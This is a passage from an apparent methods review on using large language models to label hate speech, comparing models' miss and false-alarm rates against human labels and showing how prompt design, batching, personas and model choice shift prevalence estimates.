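The missing definition may matter less than one would expect. In a preliminary test, Fasching and Lelkes gave the four instruction-tuned models 1,000 sentences with ten different prompts, some of which included a definition. Each model's labels barely changed from prompt to prompt, with agreement above 0.9 on a measure similar to kappa, and the models still disagreed with one another. But the sentences were blunt, so a definition could make little difference to their labels. Casanova and colleagues found that definitions did make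 models stricter or more lenient on real posts.

### Opposite errors against human labels

Human labels are needed to tell a strict model from an accurate one. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) used them to test three small open models, Zephyr, Mistral-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Instruct, each with about 7 billion parameters. The models labelled 500 tweets for hate speech, 43% of which were hateful, and 860 for offensive language, all from TweetEval, a public collection of labelled tweets. The prompt named the two permitted labels without defining them.

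| Task | Model | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Zephyr | 0.316 | 0.239 |
| Hate speech | Mistral | 0.051 | 0.604 |
| Hate speech | Qwen | 0.065 | 0.533 |
| Offensive language | Zephyr | 0.729 | 0.031 |
| Offensive language | Mistral | 0.312 | 0.165 |
| Offensive language | Qwen | 0.263 | 0.181 |

Mistral and Qwen found nearly all the hateful tweets but also flagged more than half of the harmless ones. Kotte calls this overcorrection. Zephyr hardly ever flagged a harmless tweet but missed almost three quarters of the offensive ones, which Kotte calls leniency.

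Both terms describe how a model behaves on one task and may not hold for another. Zephyr's two error rates for hate speech were fairly close together. On offensive language, Mistral and Qwen leaned towards leniency, because they missed a larger share of the offensive tweets than they wrongly flagged of the harmless ones. Someone who had tested Mistral only on offensive language would have expected it to undercount hate speech, but it overcounted it.

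A model's average score across tasks can hide how well it labels hate speech. Kotte also tested the models on four other tasks, including irony and sentiment, and calculated F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Qwen had the best average over all six tasks (0.697) and Zephyr the worst (0.662). For hate speech, Zephyr was the best of the three, with 0.722 against 0.662 for Qwen and 0.622 for Mistral. But Zephyr's total count of hateful tweets made it look more accurate than it was, because its misses and false alarms cancelled out.

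Kotte suspects that post-training helps to produce these patterns. Post-training is the stage in which developers teach a model that can already predict text to follow instructions and give the kind of answers people prefer. But the three models differ in their base model, training data and post-training, and any of these could be responsible. A better test would be to start with a single base model, save a copy after each stage of training, and have every copy label the same tweets with the same prompt. If false alarms jumped after one stage, that stage would probably be the cause.

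### Whether training explains the direction

In *LLM Sensitivity Challenges in Abusive Language Detection* (2025), Zhang, Hangya and Fraser had already offered an explanation, based on training, for the older models that, according to Kath and colleagues, flagged too little or too much abuse. They linked the abuse that instruction-tuned models such as Flan-T5 missed to training data in which most texts were not abusive. The developers of the stricter models, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-3.5, had also trained them on human preferences between answers, and the researchers thought this had taught the models to err on the side of caution.

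Earlier results by a different team only partly fit this. *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on implicit hate speech, which conveys hostility without swear words or slurs. Llama-2-Chat and Mixtral, an older Mistral model, flagged many harmless statements, especially ones about sensitive groups or topics, such as a news item about vandals who had targeted the home of black women. But GPT-3.5, which the other team found too strict, was fairly balanced. On one dataset, when asked a plain yes-or-no question, it missed 37% of the hateful statements and wrongly flagged about 20% of the harmless ones.

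Kotte's results are harder to reconcile with the explanation. Zephyr missed more offensive tweets than either of the other models. Kotte describes it as heavily optimised on preferences, so it should have flagged too much if the explanation were right. Mistral-Instruct also had preference training, and it erred in opposite directions on the two tasks.

Preference training may still make a model cautious in labelling if it rewards caution about harmful content, but have little effect if it only rewards helpful answers. To test this, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on the two kinds of preferences.

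The same model can also make opposite errors depending on the posts and the question. When Zhang and colleagues gave Mixtral a multiple-choice prompt, it flagged nearly every statement from two datasets, hateful or not. With the same prompt on a third dataset, it flagged no harmless statements and missed 84% of the hateful ones. The harmless statements in the third dataset were easier to classify and touched less on sensitive subjects, which may explain the lack of false alarms but not why the model missed so many hateful statements. Knowing how developers trained a model can suggest which kind of error to check for, but the check is still necessary.

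### Eight models on comments from Singapore

In *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals*, Ferrara (2026) studied 1.76 million comments from 2025 on Facebook, Reddit and YouTube pages, mostly from Singapore. The comments were in English, Chinese and Malay and mentioned at least one of eleven groups, such as Muslims, migrant workers or mainland Chinese. To choose a labeller, Ferrara compared eight open models' labels with human labels on 211 deliberately hard comments, which an earlier filter had picked out as possible hate speech.

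The published precision, recall and kappa together imply that people had labelled about 36% of the 211 comments hateful. The last column gives the share each model flagged, calculated using that figure.

| Model (parameters in billions) | Precision | Recall | Kappa | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14) | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (32) | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 21% |
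| Qwen2.5 (32) | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 (14) | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 (72) | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 21% |
| Mistral-Small (24) | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Gemma-2 (9) | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 70% |

Gemma flagged more than five times as many of these comments as Mistral-Small. Phi-4 came closest to the share that humans flagged, but it too was wrong about more than a third of the comments it flagged. The sample has only 211 comments, so Phi-4's lead of 0.06 in kappa over the DeepSeek model could easily be due to chance.

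Larger models were not reliably better. The largest of the four Qwen models had the lowest kappa. However, Ferrara ran it in a compressed form to save memory, which may have made it worse, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

A model's results in one test also do not carry over to the next. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters found over 93% of the hateful tweets in Kotte's test but 51% of the hateful comments in Ferrara's. The Mistral models that Fasching and Lelkes tested gave high scores, and the one in Kotte's test labelled 60% of harmless tweets as hateful, yet Mistral-Small missed three quarters of the hate speech here. The prompt may be one reason. Ferrara's prompt listed cases that are not hate speech, such as criticism of policies, and instructed the models to label doubtful cases as not hateful.

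Phi-4 did far better on 89 other comments, chosen to reflect the labels actually used in the study. Its kappa was 0.91, its precision 0.91 and its recall 1.00. This sample can't show how much of the corpus is hateful, although Ferrara calls it representative. The confidence interval for recall implies that about half of the 89 comments were hateful, whereas the full procedure confirmed only 3,323 hateful comments among the 1.76 million, or 0.2%.

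The perfect recall is weak evidence that the procedure missed little hate speech, because it rests on only about 40 comments that Phi-4 had left unflagged, in which the human check found none. If 1% of all unflagged comments in the corpus were hateful, the procedure would have missed about 17,600 hateful comments, five times as many as it found, and a sample of 40 would probably still contain none of them.

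The other models still did worse than Phi-4 on these easier comments. The DeepSeek model found 44% of the hateful ones (kappa 0.43), and a Qwen2.5 model found 65% (kappa 0.59). So models can disagree even on comments that were not selected for being difficult.

Ferrara concludes that the absolute prevalence of hate speech "is not well defined at the annotator level" and that researchers should rely on relative comparisons, for instance between languages. The benchmark supports the more modest conclusion that a raw count depends heavily on the model, so a single model's count is not a measurement of prevalence. When the models fail to reproduce the human labels they were compared with, the most likely reason is that they classify borderline comments poorly, not that there is nothing to measure. Prevalence is defined once a researcher has fixed the rule and the people who apply it. To show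 otherwise, Ferrara would need to find that several people using the same rule still can't agree on the 211 comments. That could well happen for some of the comments, given how often people disagree about hate speech.

Borderline cases also matter more when they are more common. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 comments are clearly hateful, 200 are borderline and the rest are clearly harmless. If all models get the clear cases right and flag between 13% and 70% of the borderline ones, their prevalence estimates will range from 1.3% to 2.4%. This range is wide, but it excludes both 0.5% and 10%, which could be enough to answer a practical question.

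Relative comparisons are safe only if a model makes similar errors in everything it compares. Phi-4's kappa on the 89 comments was 1.00 for English, 0.89 for Chinese and 0.65 for Malay. The models were given the Chinese and Malay comments in English machine translation, which may account for some of the gap. Ferrara attributes Qwen's low kappa of 0.40 on Chinese comments to an English-centric model family. That explanation is odd, because Qwen was made by the Chinese company Alibaba and, more importantly, was given the comments in English.

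Ferrara recommends anchoring any absolute rate with human labels, reporting it as a range, and repeating the analysis with a second model. This advice holds even if prevalence is well defined.

### Newer models and trained classifiers

Newer models also err more in one direction than the other. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, with human labels on about 7,800 texts that older language models had written about various identity groups. GPT-5-mini had a miss rate of 8% and a false alarm rate of about 18%. That is far better than Kotte's models did on tweets, though the texts are not comparable. Still, it labelled 748 harmless texts hateful and only 270 hateful texts harmless. The same imbalance appeared in 900 newly generated texts, where it labelled 58 harmless texts hateful and 19 hateful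 texts harmless.

Models trained on labelled examples can outperform prompted ones. In *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), Edman, Dementieva and Fraser trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 36 English datasets of hateful and otherwise harmful language. It averaged 70.3 across 17 test tasks, while GPT-5-mini, given only a prompt, averaged 55.3.

The gap was much smaller on simple labelling than in those averages. On the five main yes-or-no tasks, which involve deciding whether a text is hateful, sexist or offensive, the trained model averaged 78.2 and GPT-5-mini 74.6. GPT-5-mini scored higher on one of them, from the hate speech dataset HatEval, by 66.8 to 56.8. It trailed by the most on tasks such as marking the exact toxic words in a text or sorting sexist posts into subtypes.

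The trained model also had an advantage that most users could not give it. It was trained on the training portions of the datasets Edman and colleagues used to test it, so it had learned how those datasets' labellers tended to decide. A small trained model is worth including among the candidates if a researcher has thousands of posts labelled under the right definition. A researcher with only a codebook may do better by prompting a language model.

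GPT-5-mini is the newest labeller in any of these comparisons, and more capable models have come out since. General ability doesn't determine where a model draws the line between hateful and merely offensive speech. The published error rates are useful mainly for deciding what to check in a current model.

### When a vote among models helps

Fasching and Lelkes recommend combining several models to even out their differences, but they didn't test the idea. Whether it works depends on how the models' errors are related.

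Three models like the one in the earlier example with 1,000 posts would each find 80% of the hateful posts and wrongly flag 4% of the harmless ones. If their errors are independent, a majority vote raises recall to about 90% and lowers the false alarm rate to about 0.5%. Among 50 hateful and 950 harmless posts, the vote would flag 45 of the hateful ones and four or five of the harmless ones, whereas a single model would flag 40 and 38. If the three models always make the same mistakes, the vote gives the same result as a single model.

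A majority vote can even make the labels worse when most of the models err in the same direction. If Kotte's three models voted on hate speech and their errors were independent, the majority would miss only 4% of the hateful tweets but wrongly flag 44% of the harmless ones. Zephyr alone wrongly flagged 24%, but Mistral and Qwen would outvote it. Adding more models like those two would make the result worse.

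Flagging a tweet only when the same three models all label it hate speech would lower the false alarm rate to about 8% but raise the miss rate to 39%. This rule could make sense for automatic removal, but it would be a poor way to count hate speech.

In *From Ground Trust to Truth* (2025), Yu, Yun and colleagues collected 9.28 million Korean comments on political news from 2024 and labelled each one as offensive or not in three ways. The first was a vote among five classifiers, each trained on a different set of human-labelled texts from 2022 or earlier. The second was a vote among three language models with five prompts each. In the third, copies of a language model argued for and against calling the comment offensive, and then another copy decided.

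For comments on the presidential office, a vote among trained classifiers put the offensive share at 60%, while a vote among language models and the debate both put it at 80%. The other topics showed a similar gap. Yu and colleagues had no human labels for these comments, so it's unclear which figure is closer to the truth. The classifiers may have missed new insults because their training data was old, or the language models may have been too strict. The match between the debate and the language models' vote is only weak evidence for the higher figure, because the debate used one of the three models that voted.

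Kath and colleagues report a more encouraging result from a project on media bias. Three language models produced 48,330 labels by majority vote. Small classifiers trained on those labels did about as well as classifiers trained on expert labels, and better than the three language models themselves. Majority voting may have removed some of the individual models' errors from the labels, though the extra training could also account for part of the gain.

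A small set of human labels can show whether a vote is likely to help. One can count how many of model A's false alarms, the harmless posts it flags, model B also flags. If B has a false alarm rate of 10% and flags about 10% of A's false alarms, its false alarms are roughly independent of A's and it will add useful information. If it flags 60% of them, the two models tend to make the same mistakes and their agreement means little. The same check on hateful posts shows whether the models miss the same ones. Hateful and harmless posts have to be checked separately because two accurate models will agree on most posts overall, even if their errors are independent.

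Models from different developers are a sensible starting point for a vote, but they may still make the same errors. Repeated runs of one model mostly remove random variation and don't change how strict it generally is.

### Comparing candidates on one's own posts

The most useful way to compare models is to test them on posts from the platform and period under study, labelled by people using the study's definition of hate speech. Published benchmarks can narrow down the candidates but can't settle the choice, as the changing results for the Qwen and Mistral models show.

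Kotte suggests labelling 50 to 100 posts, with enough from each category, before using a model on a whole collection. That would be enough to identify a model that misses 73% of offensive posts or flags 60% of harmless ones, but not to show which of two good models is better. If a model finds 40 of 50 hateful posts, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. Choosing between two good models requires several hundred labelled posts, and the informative ones are those on which the models disagree.

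A random sample may contain hardly any hateful posts, so researchers usually have to add posts that look suspicious. They should not add only posts that one of the candidate models has flagged, because the test would then leave out hate speech that every model misses. The harmless posts should include ordinary ones as well as heated discussions of religion or migration. If they all come from such discussions, the false alarm rate will probably be higher than on the platform as a whole. If researchers record how likely each post was to be selected, they can weight the results afterwards.

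A comparison of models should include both false positive and false negative rates, because accuracy can favour a model that misses most of the hate speech. On Ferrara's 211 hard comments, Mistral-Small labelled about 69% correctly and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model about 66%. But Mistral-Small found only 25% of the hateful comments, while the Qwen model found 65%.

Which errors are tolerable depends on the use. Gemma had the lowest kappa of the eight models, but it could be a reasonable choice for screening comments before human review, since it found 84% of the hateful comments and reviewers could discard its many false alarms. For removing comments without review, the DeepSeek model would be the least bad because it had the highest precision, but more than a quarter of its removals would still be wrong. A researcher estimating prevalence needs stable, well-measured error rates in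 order to correct the count with human labels. An auditor should also avoid the model that the platform uses.

Refusals and unusable answers need to be counted separately. In Fasching and Lelkes's test, Mistral Large refused most often on sentences with slurs, so dropping those refusals would remove many of the worst sentences from the results. In Becker and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini gave an answer outside the permitted labels for 124 texts, 70 of which people judged hateful.

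Finally, researchers should record the exact model version and the date of use, and keep the labelled posts. Providers replace models, and an endpoint whose name ends in "latest" can change without the user doing anything. Researchers can run the new version on the old posts to check whether its errors have changed, so that they don't mistake such a change for a rise or fall in hate speech.

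## Writing the prompt and testing how far it changes the result

Once researchers have a definition and a model, they write the prompt, which contains the definition, the permitted labels and the post. They also decide whether the model judges one post at a time or several, which question it answers first, whether it states its confidence, and how the request is worded. Together these choices make up the task design, and they can move the share of posts that a model labels hateful by more than ten percentage points. They can also affect cost. Reiter and colleagues, for example, cut their bill by about 76% by sending tweets in batches of six.

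### Twelve designs on the same tweets

Reiter and colleagues varied three features of the task and kept the definitions and basic instructions the same. A model answered the questions about offensive language and hate speech in separate prompts, in one prompt with offensive language first, or in one prompt with hate speech first. It received tweets one at a time or in batches of six. It gave labels alone or with a confidence score from 0 to 100%. These options combine into twelve designs, any of which would look reasonable in a published study.

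Seven models then labelled the 3,000 tweets from Kern and colleagues' experiment under every design, three times each. They were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4, three of Meta's Llama models and two from Mistral. When a model repeated the task under the same design, it mostly gave the same labels, with a median kappa of 0.91. When the design changed, the median kappa between the same model's labels fell to 0.76. Against the majority label of the human labellers it was 0.54. (All three medians cover offensive language and hate speech together.)

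The estimated share of hateful tweets ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across the 84 combinations of model and design. Much of that range came from differences between models, whose averages ran from 18.6% for GPT-5.4 to 39.8% for GPT-4o-mini. But the design also affected each model's labels. GPT-5.4 changed its hate-speech label for 14.6% of the tweets under at least one design, and Mistral Large 3 for 37.9%.

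The next table gives the estimated effect of each choice, in percentage points, on the share of tweets labelled hateful. The starting share is for separate questions, single tweets and no confidence score.

| Model | Starting share | Batches of six | Both questions, offensive first | Both questions, hate speech first | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.4% | −3.3 | −5.5 | −3.3 | +2.0 |
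| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | +3.6 | +1.4 | +0.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 36.2% | +11.0 | −1.4 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 35.5% | −4.2 | +4.9 | +0.1 | +1.0 |
| Llama 4 | 34.9% | −0.8 | +7.5 | +3.8 | +2.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 24.2% | +8.8 | +11.7 | +0.4 | +1.3 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 34.0% | −2.2 | −2.6 | +2.3 | −0.2 |

Batching raised the figure for three models and lowered it for four. Apart from the smallest Llama model, which was erratic even when it repeated the same task, batching raised the figure for the two most lenient models and lowered it for the four stricter ones, but six models are too few to establish a rule. Reiter and colleagues did not test why batching had these effects. One possible explanation is that a model judges a tweet partly by comparison with others in the batch, which could change its labels for borderline tweets in either direction,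 depending on how strict the model usually is.

The average effect of a prompt change does not help correct a particular model's figure. Asking models for their confidence lowered the share of tweets labelled hateful by 1.0 point on average, but the smallest Llama model accounts for the whole decline. For the other six models, the share rose by an average of 0.9 points.

### What the design adds to the margin of error

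To find out how much each choice contributes to the uncertainty of a prevalence estimate, Reiter and colleagues split every estimate into a sum:

estimate = overall average + effect of the model + effect of the design + extra effect of this design on this model + variation between runs

In symbols, for model *m*, design *d* and run *r*:

p̂(m,d,r) = μ + η(m) + δ(d) + ζ(m,d) + ε(m,d,r)

GPT-4o-mini has a positive η because it labels more tweets hateful than the average model. The term ζ is needed because the same design changes different models' results by different amounts. Each effect has its own variance, which measures how widely it differs between models, designs or runs. The variances can be added, and Reiter and colleagues count δ and ζ together as the contribution of task design because choosing a design brings both effects.

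They then added the ordinary sampling variance, p(1 − p)/n, where p is the average share of hateful tweets and n the number of tweets. It describes how much the estimate would vary if someone drew a different set of tweets. For hate speech, the uncertainty grows as follows, with the first two columns of figures in percentage points:

| Source added | Standard deviation of this source | 95% half-width so far | Variance so far, relative to sampling alone |
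|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling of 3,000 tweets | 0.86 | ±1.7 | 1 |
| Repeated runs | 0.38 | ±1.8 | 1.2 |
| Task design | 5.72 | ±11.4 | 45.5 |
| Choice of model | 6.93 | ±17.7 | 110.6 |

The margin of error is 1.7 points if it covers only sampling error, and 17.7 points if it also covers the uncertainty due to model and design, which Reiter and colleagues call instrument uncertainty. For offensive language, the margin grows from 1.5 to 12.8 points, and the variance grows by a factor of 76.7.

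The half-width is more useful to report than the factor of 110.6, because the factor depends much more on the number of tweets. With 3,000 tweets, the sampling variance is about 0.74 squared percentage points, and the other sources add about 80.9. With 300 tweets, the sampling variance would be 7.4 and the total 88.3, so the factor would be only about 12. With 30,000 tweets, it would be about 1,100. The half-width would fall only from 18.4 points with 300 tweets to 17.6 with 30,000.

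Even the half-width applies only to someone who picks one of these seven models and twelve designs at random. A researcher who has compared the models with human labels can rule some of them out. Once the researcher has settled on a model, only the design can still vary, and it changes some models' estimates far more than others'. If the effects in the first table simply add up, GPT-5.4's estimates would range from about 15.5% to 22% and Mistral Large 3's from about 24% to 46%.

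The tweets all contain words from a list of hateful terms, so many are borderline. In a random sample of a platform's posts, most would be plainly harmless under every design, and the estimates would differ by fewer percentage points, although one could still be twice another. However, Reiter and colleagues left out several choices that could widen these differences, including the wording of the prompt and the choice of examples.

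Task design also affects human labellers, but less than it affects models. The share of hate-speech labels had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across the five arrangements that Kern and colleagues gave to human labellers, and 5.1 points, 1.9 times as much, across the six model designs without confidence scores. For offensive language, the ratio was 1.4. The comparison is a little biased against the models, because the two sets of designs were different and each human arrangement averaged over about 180 people, whose individual reactions partly cancel out.

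A trial with human labellers can't replace a trial with the model, because the same change may affect them in opposite ways. Putting both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points but raised the share that models called offensive by an average of 2.7 points.

### Why repetition, more posts and confidence scores miss the problem

Running the same prompt again changes only the last term in the sum, the random variation between runs. The effects of the model and the design stay the same, so the results agree closely even if another reasonable design would have given a very different figure. Many researchers set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero. This removes most of the variation between runs but does not change the effect of the design.

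Labelling more posts reduces only the sampling error. If they are all labelled with a single prompt, the published margin of error will narrow, but the estimate will depend on the prompt as much as before.

Stated confidence is more informative than either, though it doesn't solve the problem. Reiter and colleagues grouped labels by the model's stated confidence and compared that confidence with how often the labels matched a second label. If labels with 90% confidence match 80% of the time, the gap is 10 points. For hate speech, the average gap was 5.9 points against the same model's label under another design, 9.6 against another run of the same design, 11.1 against the human majority and 16.3 against an individual human labeller.

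Confidence gives some indication of stability across designs in Reiter and colleagues' figures, although they conclude that it doesn't measure it. The smallest gap was for a change of design, and low confidence also helped to identify the tweets whose labels changed. When a tweet whose hate-speech label changed across designs was paired with one whose label did not, GPT-5.4 had been less confident about the first in about 93% of pairs, compared with 68% for the smallest Llama model.

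Confidence scores can't show how far the estimated share of hateful tweets will move under another design. Suppose a model is unsure about 300 of 3,000 tweets. If another design changes 150 of them from harmless to hateful and 150 the other way, the share stays the same, but if it changes all 300 from harmless to hateful, the share rises by ten percentage points. The confidence scores could be identical in both cases. Dropping the uncertain tweets doesn't help, because it removes the borderline cases that a prevalence estimate has to account for.

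Confidence scores also depend on the prompt design. All seven models gave lower scores when they received the same tweets in batches, by 6.6 points on average for offensive language. Asking for confidence scores changes some of the labels too, as the table of effects shows.

### Wording and assigned personas

Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, tested prompt wording on a task unrelated to hate speech. Two models from 2024 sorted 500 questions by the kind of answer needed, such as a person, a place or a number. Liu wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning, half of them formal and half conversational, and set the temperature to zero. Depending on the prompt, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8%, and that of the smallest Llama 3.1 model from 39.2% to 75.6%.

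GPT-4o-mini did best when Liu asked it to examine the meaning of the question and identify the type of answer, and worst when Liu asked what kind of answer someone posing the question would expect. Both prompts listed the six categories without defining them, so it was unclear, for instance, what counted as an "entity". Clear definitions might have reduced the effect of the wording.

The labels varied less between prompts on Liu's second task, which was to rate the truth of political claims. Liu attributes this to the factual knowledge the task requires. But Liu's measure of agreement for graded labels counts near misses as partial agreement, which also makes these ratings look more stable.

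Hate speech probably falls between these extremes, depending on the posts. Fasching and Lelkes saw hardly any change across ten prompts, but their template sentences were blunt. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, most models changed their labels between prompts more often on texts that people disagreed about, though a Mistral model did the opposite. Testing a prompt on obvious cases can therefore make it look more robust than it will be on contested ones.

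No general rule for wording prompts well has emerged. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied a related task, in which models score texts. It compared 50 prompts on six features, including the role given to the model and whether the instruction was a command or a description of the task. None of the six consistently raised agreement between models.

Some older results on toxic language are still useful for drafting a prompt. In *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (2024), shortening the prompt made every model less accurate at labelling toxicity, and asking for a numerical score instead of a label lowered accuracy for every model but one. Adding a definition helped ChatGPT, while asking for an explanation made one small model worse. So it makes sense to start with full instructions and ask directly for a label, then check whether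 these effects hold for the current model.

Changing one thing at a time also helps. When Melis and colleagues compared definitions of hate speech, they worded each element identically wherever it appeared. If a longer definition gave a different result, they could attribute the difference to the added element rather than to new phrasing elsewhere. A researcher revising a codebook can do the same.

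Liu also tested a majority vote among one model's answers to several prompts. With ten prompts, the spread in agreement was about 90% smaller than with single prompts, and accuracy was about 9% higher. Such a vote reduces the effect of any one wording, but it costs ten times as much and, like a vote among models, can't correct errors the answers share.

Adding a persona is a more drastic change to the prompt. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, gave models thousands of invented character descriptions and had them complete a political questionnaire as each character. For every model, they picked 400 characters with extreme political positions and had the model label 10,000 statements for hate speech in those roles. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters was 78.0% accurate without a persona and 78.3% accurate on average with one. But it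 labelled 31.5% of the statements hateful when playing right-wing authoritarians and 36.7% when playing left-wing libertarians.

Accuracy barely changed because, with the left-wing libertarian personas, the model found more of the hateful statements (83.5% instead of 73.8%) but also wrongly flagged more non-hateful ones. The published precision and recall imply that about 22% of the statements were hateful according to the human labels, so the model overcounted with both sets of personas, and its general strictness made a bigger difference than the persona did.

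Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, found much larger effects in small models. They assigned the models personalities from the Myers–Briggs test, a popular questionnaire that sorts people into 16 types. On tweets that people had labelled hateful or offensive, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters gave opposite labels 63% of the time when assigned two similar personalities. With one of them, it leaned towards "yes" on every tweet, so the disagreement is better evidence of a broken labeller than of an effect of personality.

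Yuan and colleagues also asked 293 people to label 20 tweets and state their own personality type. The share of tweets labelled hateful ranged from less than half for a few types to 67.5% for the most severe. The 16 types averaged about 18 people each, so differences between single types could easily be due to chance. The survey therefore only weakly supports using personality-type personas to imitate human labellers.

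Unless a study is about different points of view, the simplest prompt is one without a persona or incidental information about the post's author or other people's opinions. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) cites earlier work in which hints about party, place and a suggested answer changed models' labels. Where context is relevant to the definition, as with a reclaimed slur, the researcher should supply it in the same form for every post.

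### How model labels lead to wrong conclusions

Researchers often want to know whether one group of texts contains more of something than another. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how often model labels give the wrong answer to such questions. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published research, three of them on hate speech, and had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

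For each hypothesis, they ran the same statistical test twice, once with human labels and once with a model's, and treated the result from the human labels as correct. They use "LLM hacking" for any wrong conclusion that results from the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not the researcher intended it. The next table shows how often each kind of error occurred with one of the best models and with the smallest Llama model.

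| Error | Meaning | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 (1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | finding a difference where the human labels show none | 26% | 26% |
| Type II | missing a difference that the human labels show | 32% | 59% |
| Type S | finding a significant difference in the wrong direction | 4% | 16% |
| Type M | average error in the size of a correctly detected difference | 41% | 77% |

Baumann and colleagues combine the first three into one figure by averaging the error rate for hypotheses where no difference exists and the error rate for those where one does. This average is 31% for GPT-4o and 50% for the small model. Labels assigned at random would give about 53%, only slightly worse than the small model. A researcher's actual risk depends on how many of the tested differences are real.

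Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. Baumann and colleagues counted a wrong conclusion if the human labels gave a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels gave 0.06, although the two results hardly differ. Near the usual threshold of 0.05, false positives approached 70%. But errors were also common far from the threshold, and a significant result in the wrong direction is more serious than a p-value that narrowly crosses it. The researchers had also removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed, so the tasks were probably easier than real ones.

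On one task, some combinations of model and prompt agreed well with people's labels, with an F1 score of 93%, but still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Wrong conclusions were no less common on tasks where people agreed closely with each other. A model can label nearly every text correctly and still distort a comparison between two groups if its few errors are concentrated in one of them.

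Prompt style had little to do with whether conclusions were right or wrong. How detailed the prompt was and whether it contained examples accounted for less than 1% of the variation that the researchers could explain. This need not contradict Reiter and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. A feature that helps in one task and hurts in another can matter a great deal in each and still have little effect on average.

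Researchers who can choose the model and prompt can also easily manufacture a result, and readers who see only the chosen combination can't tell. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 98.1% of those with a real difference, at least one combination hid it, and for 68.3% at least one reversed it. Even with only the seven best models, at least one combination produced a false positive for 69.7% of the hypotheses with no difference.

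Baumann and colleagues tested 21 remedies that combined different ways to choose texts for human labelling, use those labels and select a model. Replacing some model labels with human ones left false positives at 30% to 38%. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, the rate was around 10%. Statistical corrections also reduced false positives, but they raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. Picking the model that did best on the human-labelled texts lowered the overall risk by about four points compared with always using GPT-4o.

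With 1,000 human labels, leaving out the model labels was the safest option on average and reduced the overall risk to about 20%. A researcher with that many human labels may therefore not need a model for a simple comparison between two groups. With very few human labels, adding a strong model's labels could lower the risk. The study included no models newer than 2025, so error rates may have fallen since, but any model's labels can be checked against human labels in the same way.

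### Testing a prompt before relying on it

Survey researchers face a similar problem with questionnaires. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), from a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), proposes four criteria for evaluating AI tools in the field. The questions and checks below apply these criteria to hate speech.

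| Criterion | Question | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does the model apply the study's definition? | Label posts on which two definitions differ |
| Performance | How often is it right? | Compare with reference labels, counting misses and false alarms separately |
| Sensitivity | Would another reasonable design change the result? | Run several designs on the same posts |
| Reliability | Does the same design give the same result again? | Repeat the run now, and at intervals on a fixed set of posts |

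A model that gives the same labels every time may still be applying the wrong definition, so a good result on one criterion doesn't make up for a bad one on another. Rothschild and colleagues recommend setting the required level of performance before using the tool, and they warn that strong sensitivity to small changes can mean the task itself is flawed.

A sensitivity test starts with a written list of reasonable designs. A design is reasonable if the researcher would have agreed to publish its results before seeing them. The list should cover the choices that could plausibly change which texts are labelled hateful, such as batching, question order and two or three prompt wordings. It should also include the main design, or the rule for choosing it with human labels. The researcher should also set a rule for designs that perform badly or return many unusable answers, so that nobody can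 later exclude a design because its figure was inconvenient.

Pre-registration means depositing this plan, with a date, before the labelling starts. Baumann and colleagues recommend it, together with reporting the results of every registered combination. Registration alone wouldn't stop someone from testing many prompts privately beforehand, but it does commit them to the designs on the list, and a convenient result is harder to find if several different designs have to support it.

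The next step is to run every design on the same posts, so that differences can't come from the sample. Suppose a researcher tries eight designs on 1,000 posts. The main design flags 62 posts, and the others flag between 51 and 90. The researcher would report 6.2% flagged, with a range of 5.1% to 9.0% across designs. These percentages still need correcting with human labels before they can serve as estimates of prevalence.

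Counting the changes in each direction shows whether a difference is more than noise. Suppose the strictest design changes 34 labels from harmless to hateful and six from hateful to harmless, a net change of 28. If both directions were equally likely, 40 changes would produce a net change of more than 12 only about one time in twenty. The strictest design therefore has a lower threshold for labelling something hateful.

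Reading those 40 posts may show why. If most of them criticise a religion without attacking its followers, the definition probably needs a clearer rule about such criticism. The researcher can add the rule and repeat the test, preferably on new posts, because a rule written to fit those 40 posts may not help with others. The published account should include the first test too.

Reiter and colleagues point out that two designs are enough to reveal a problem but not to measure the full range of results. Cost is rarely a reason to stop at two. At the prices they paid for GPT-5.4, labelling 500 posts once for both questions in a single prompt cost less than a dollar per design. Researchers should repeat the test for each candidate model, since a design that barely changes one model's results can shift another's by ten points.

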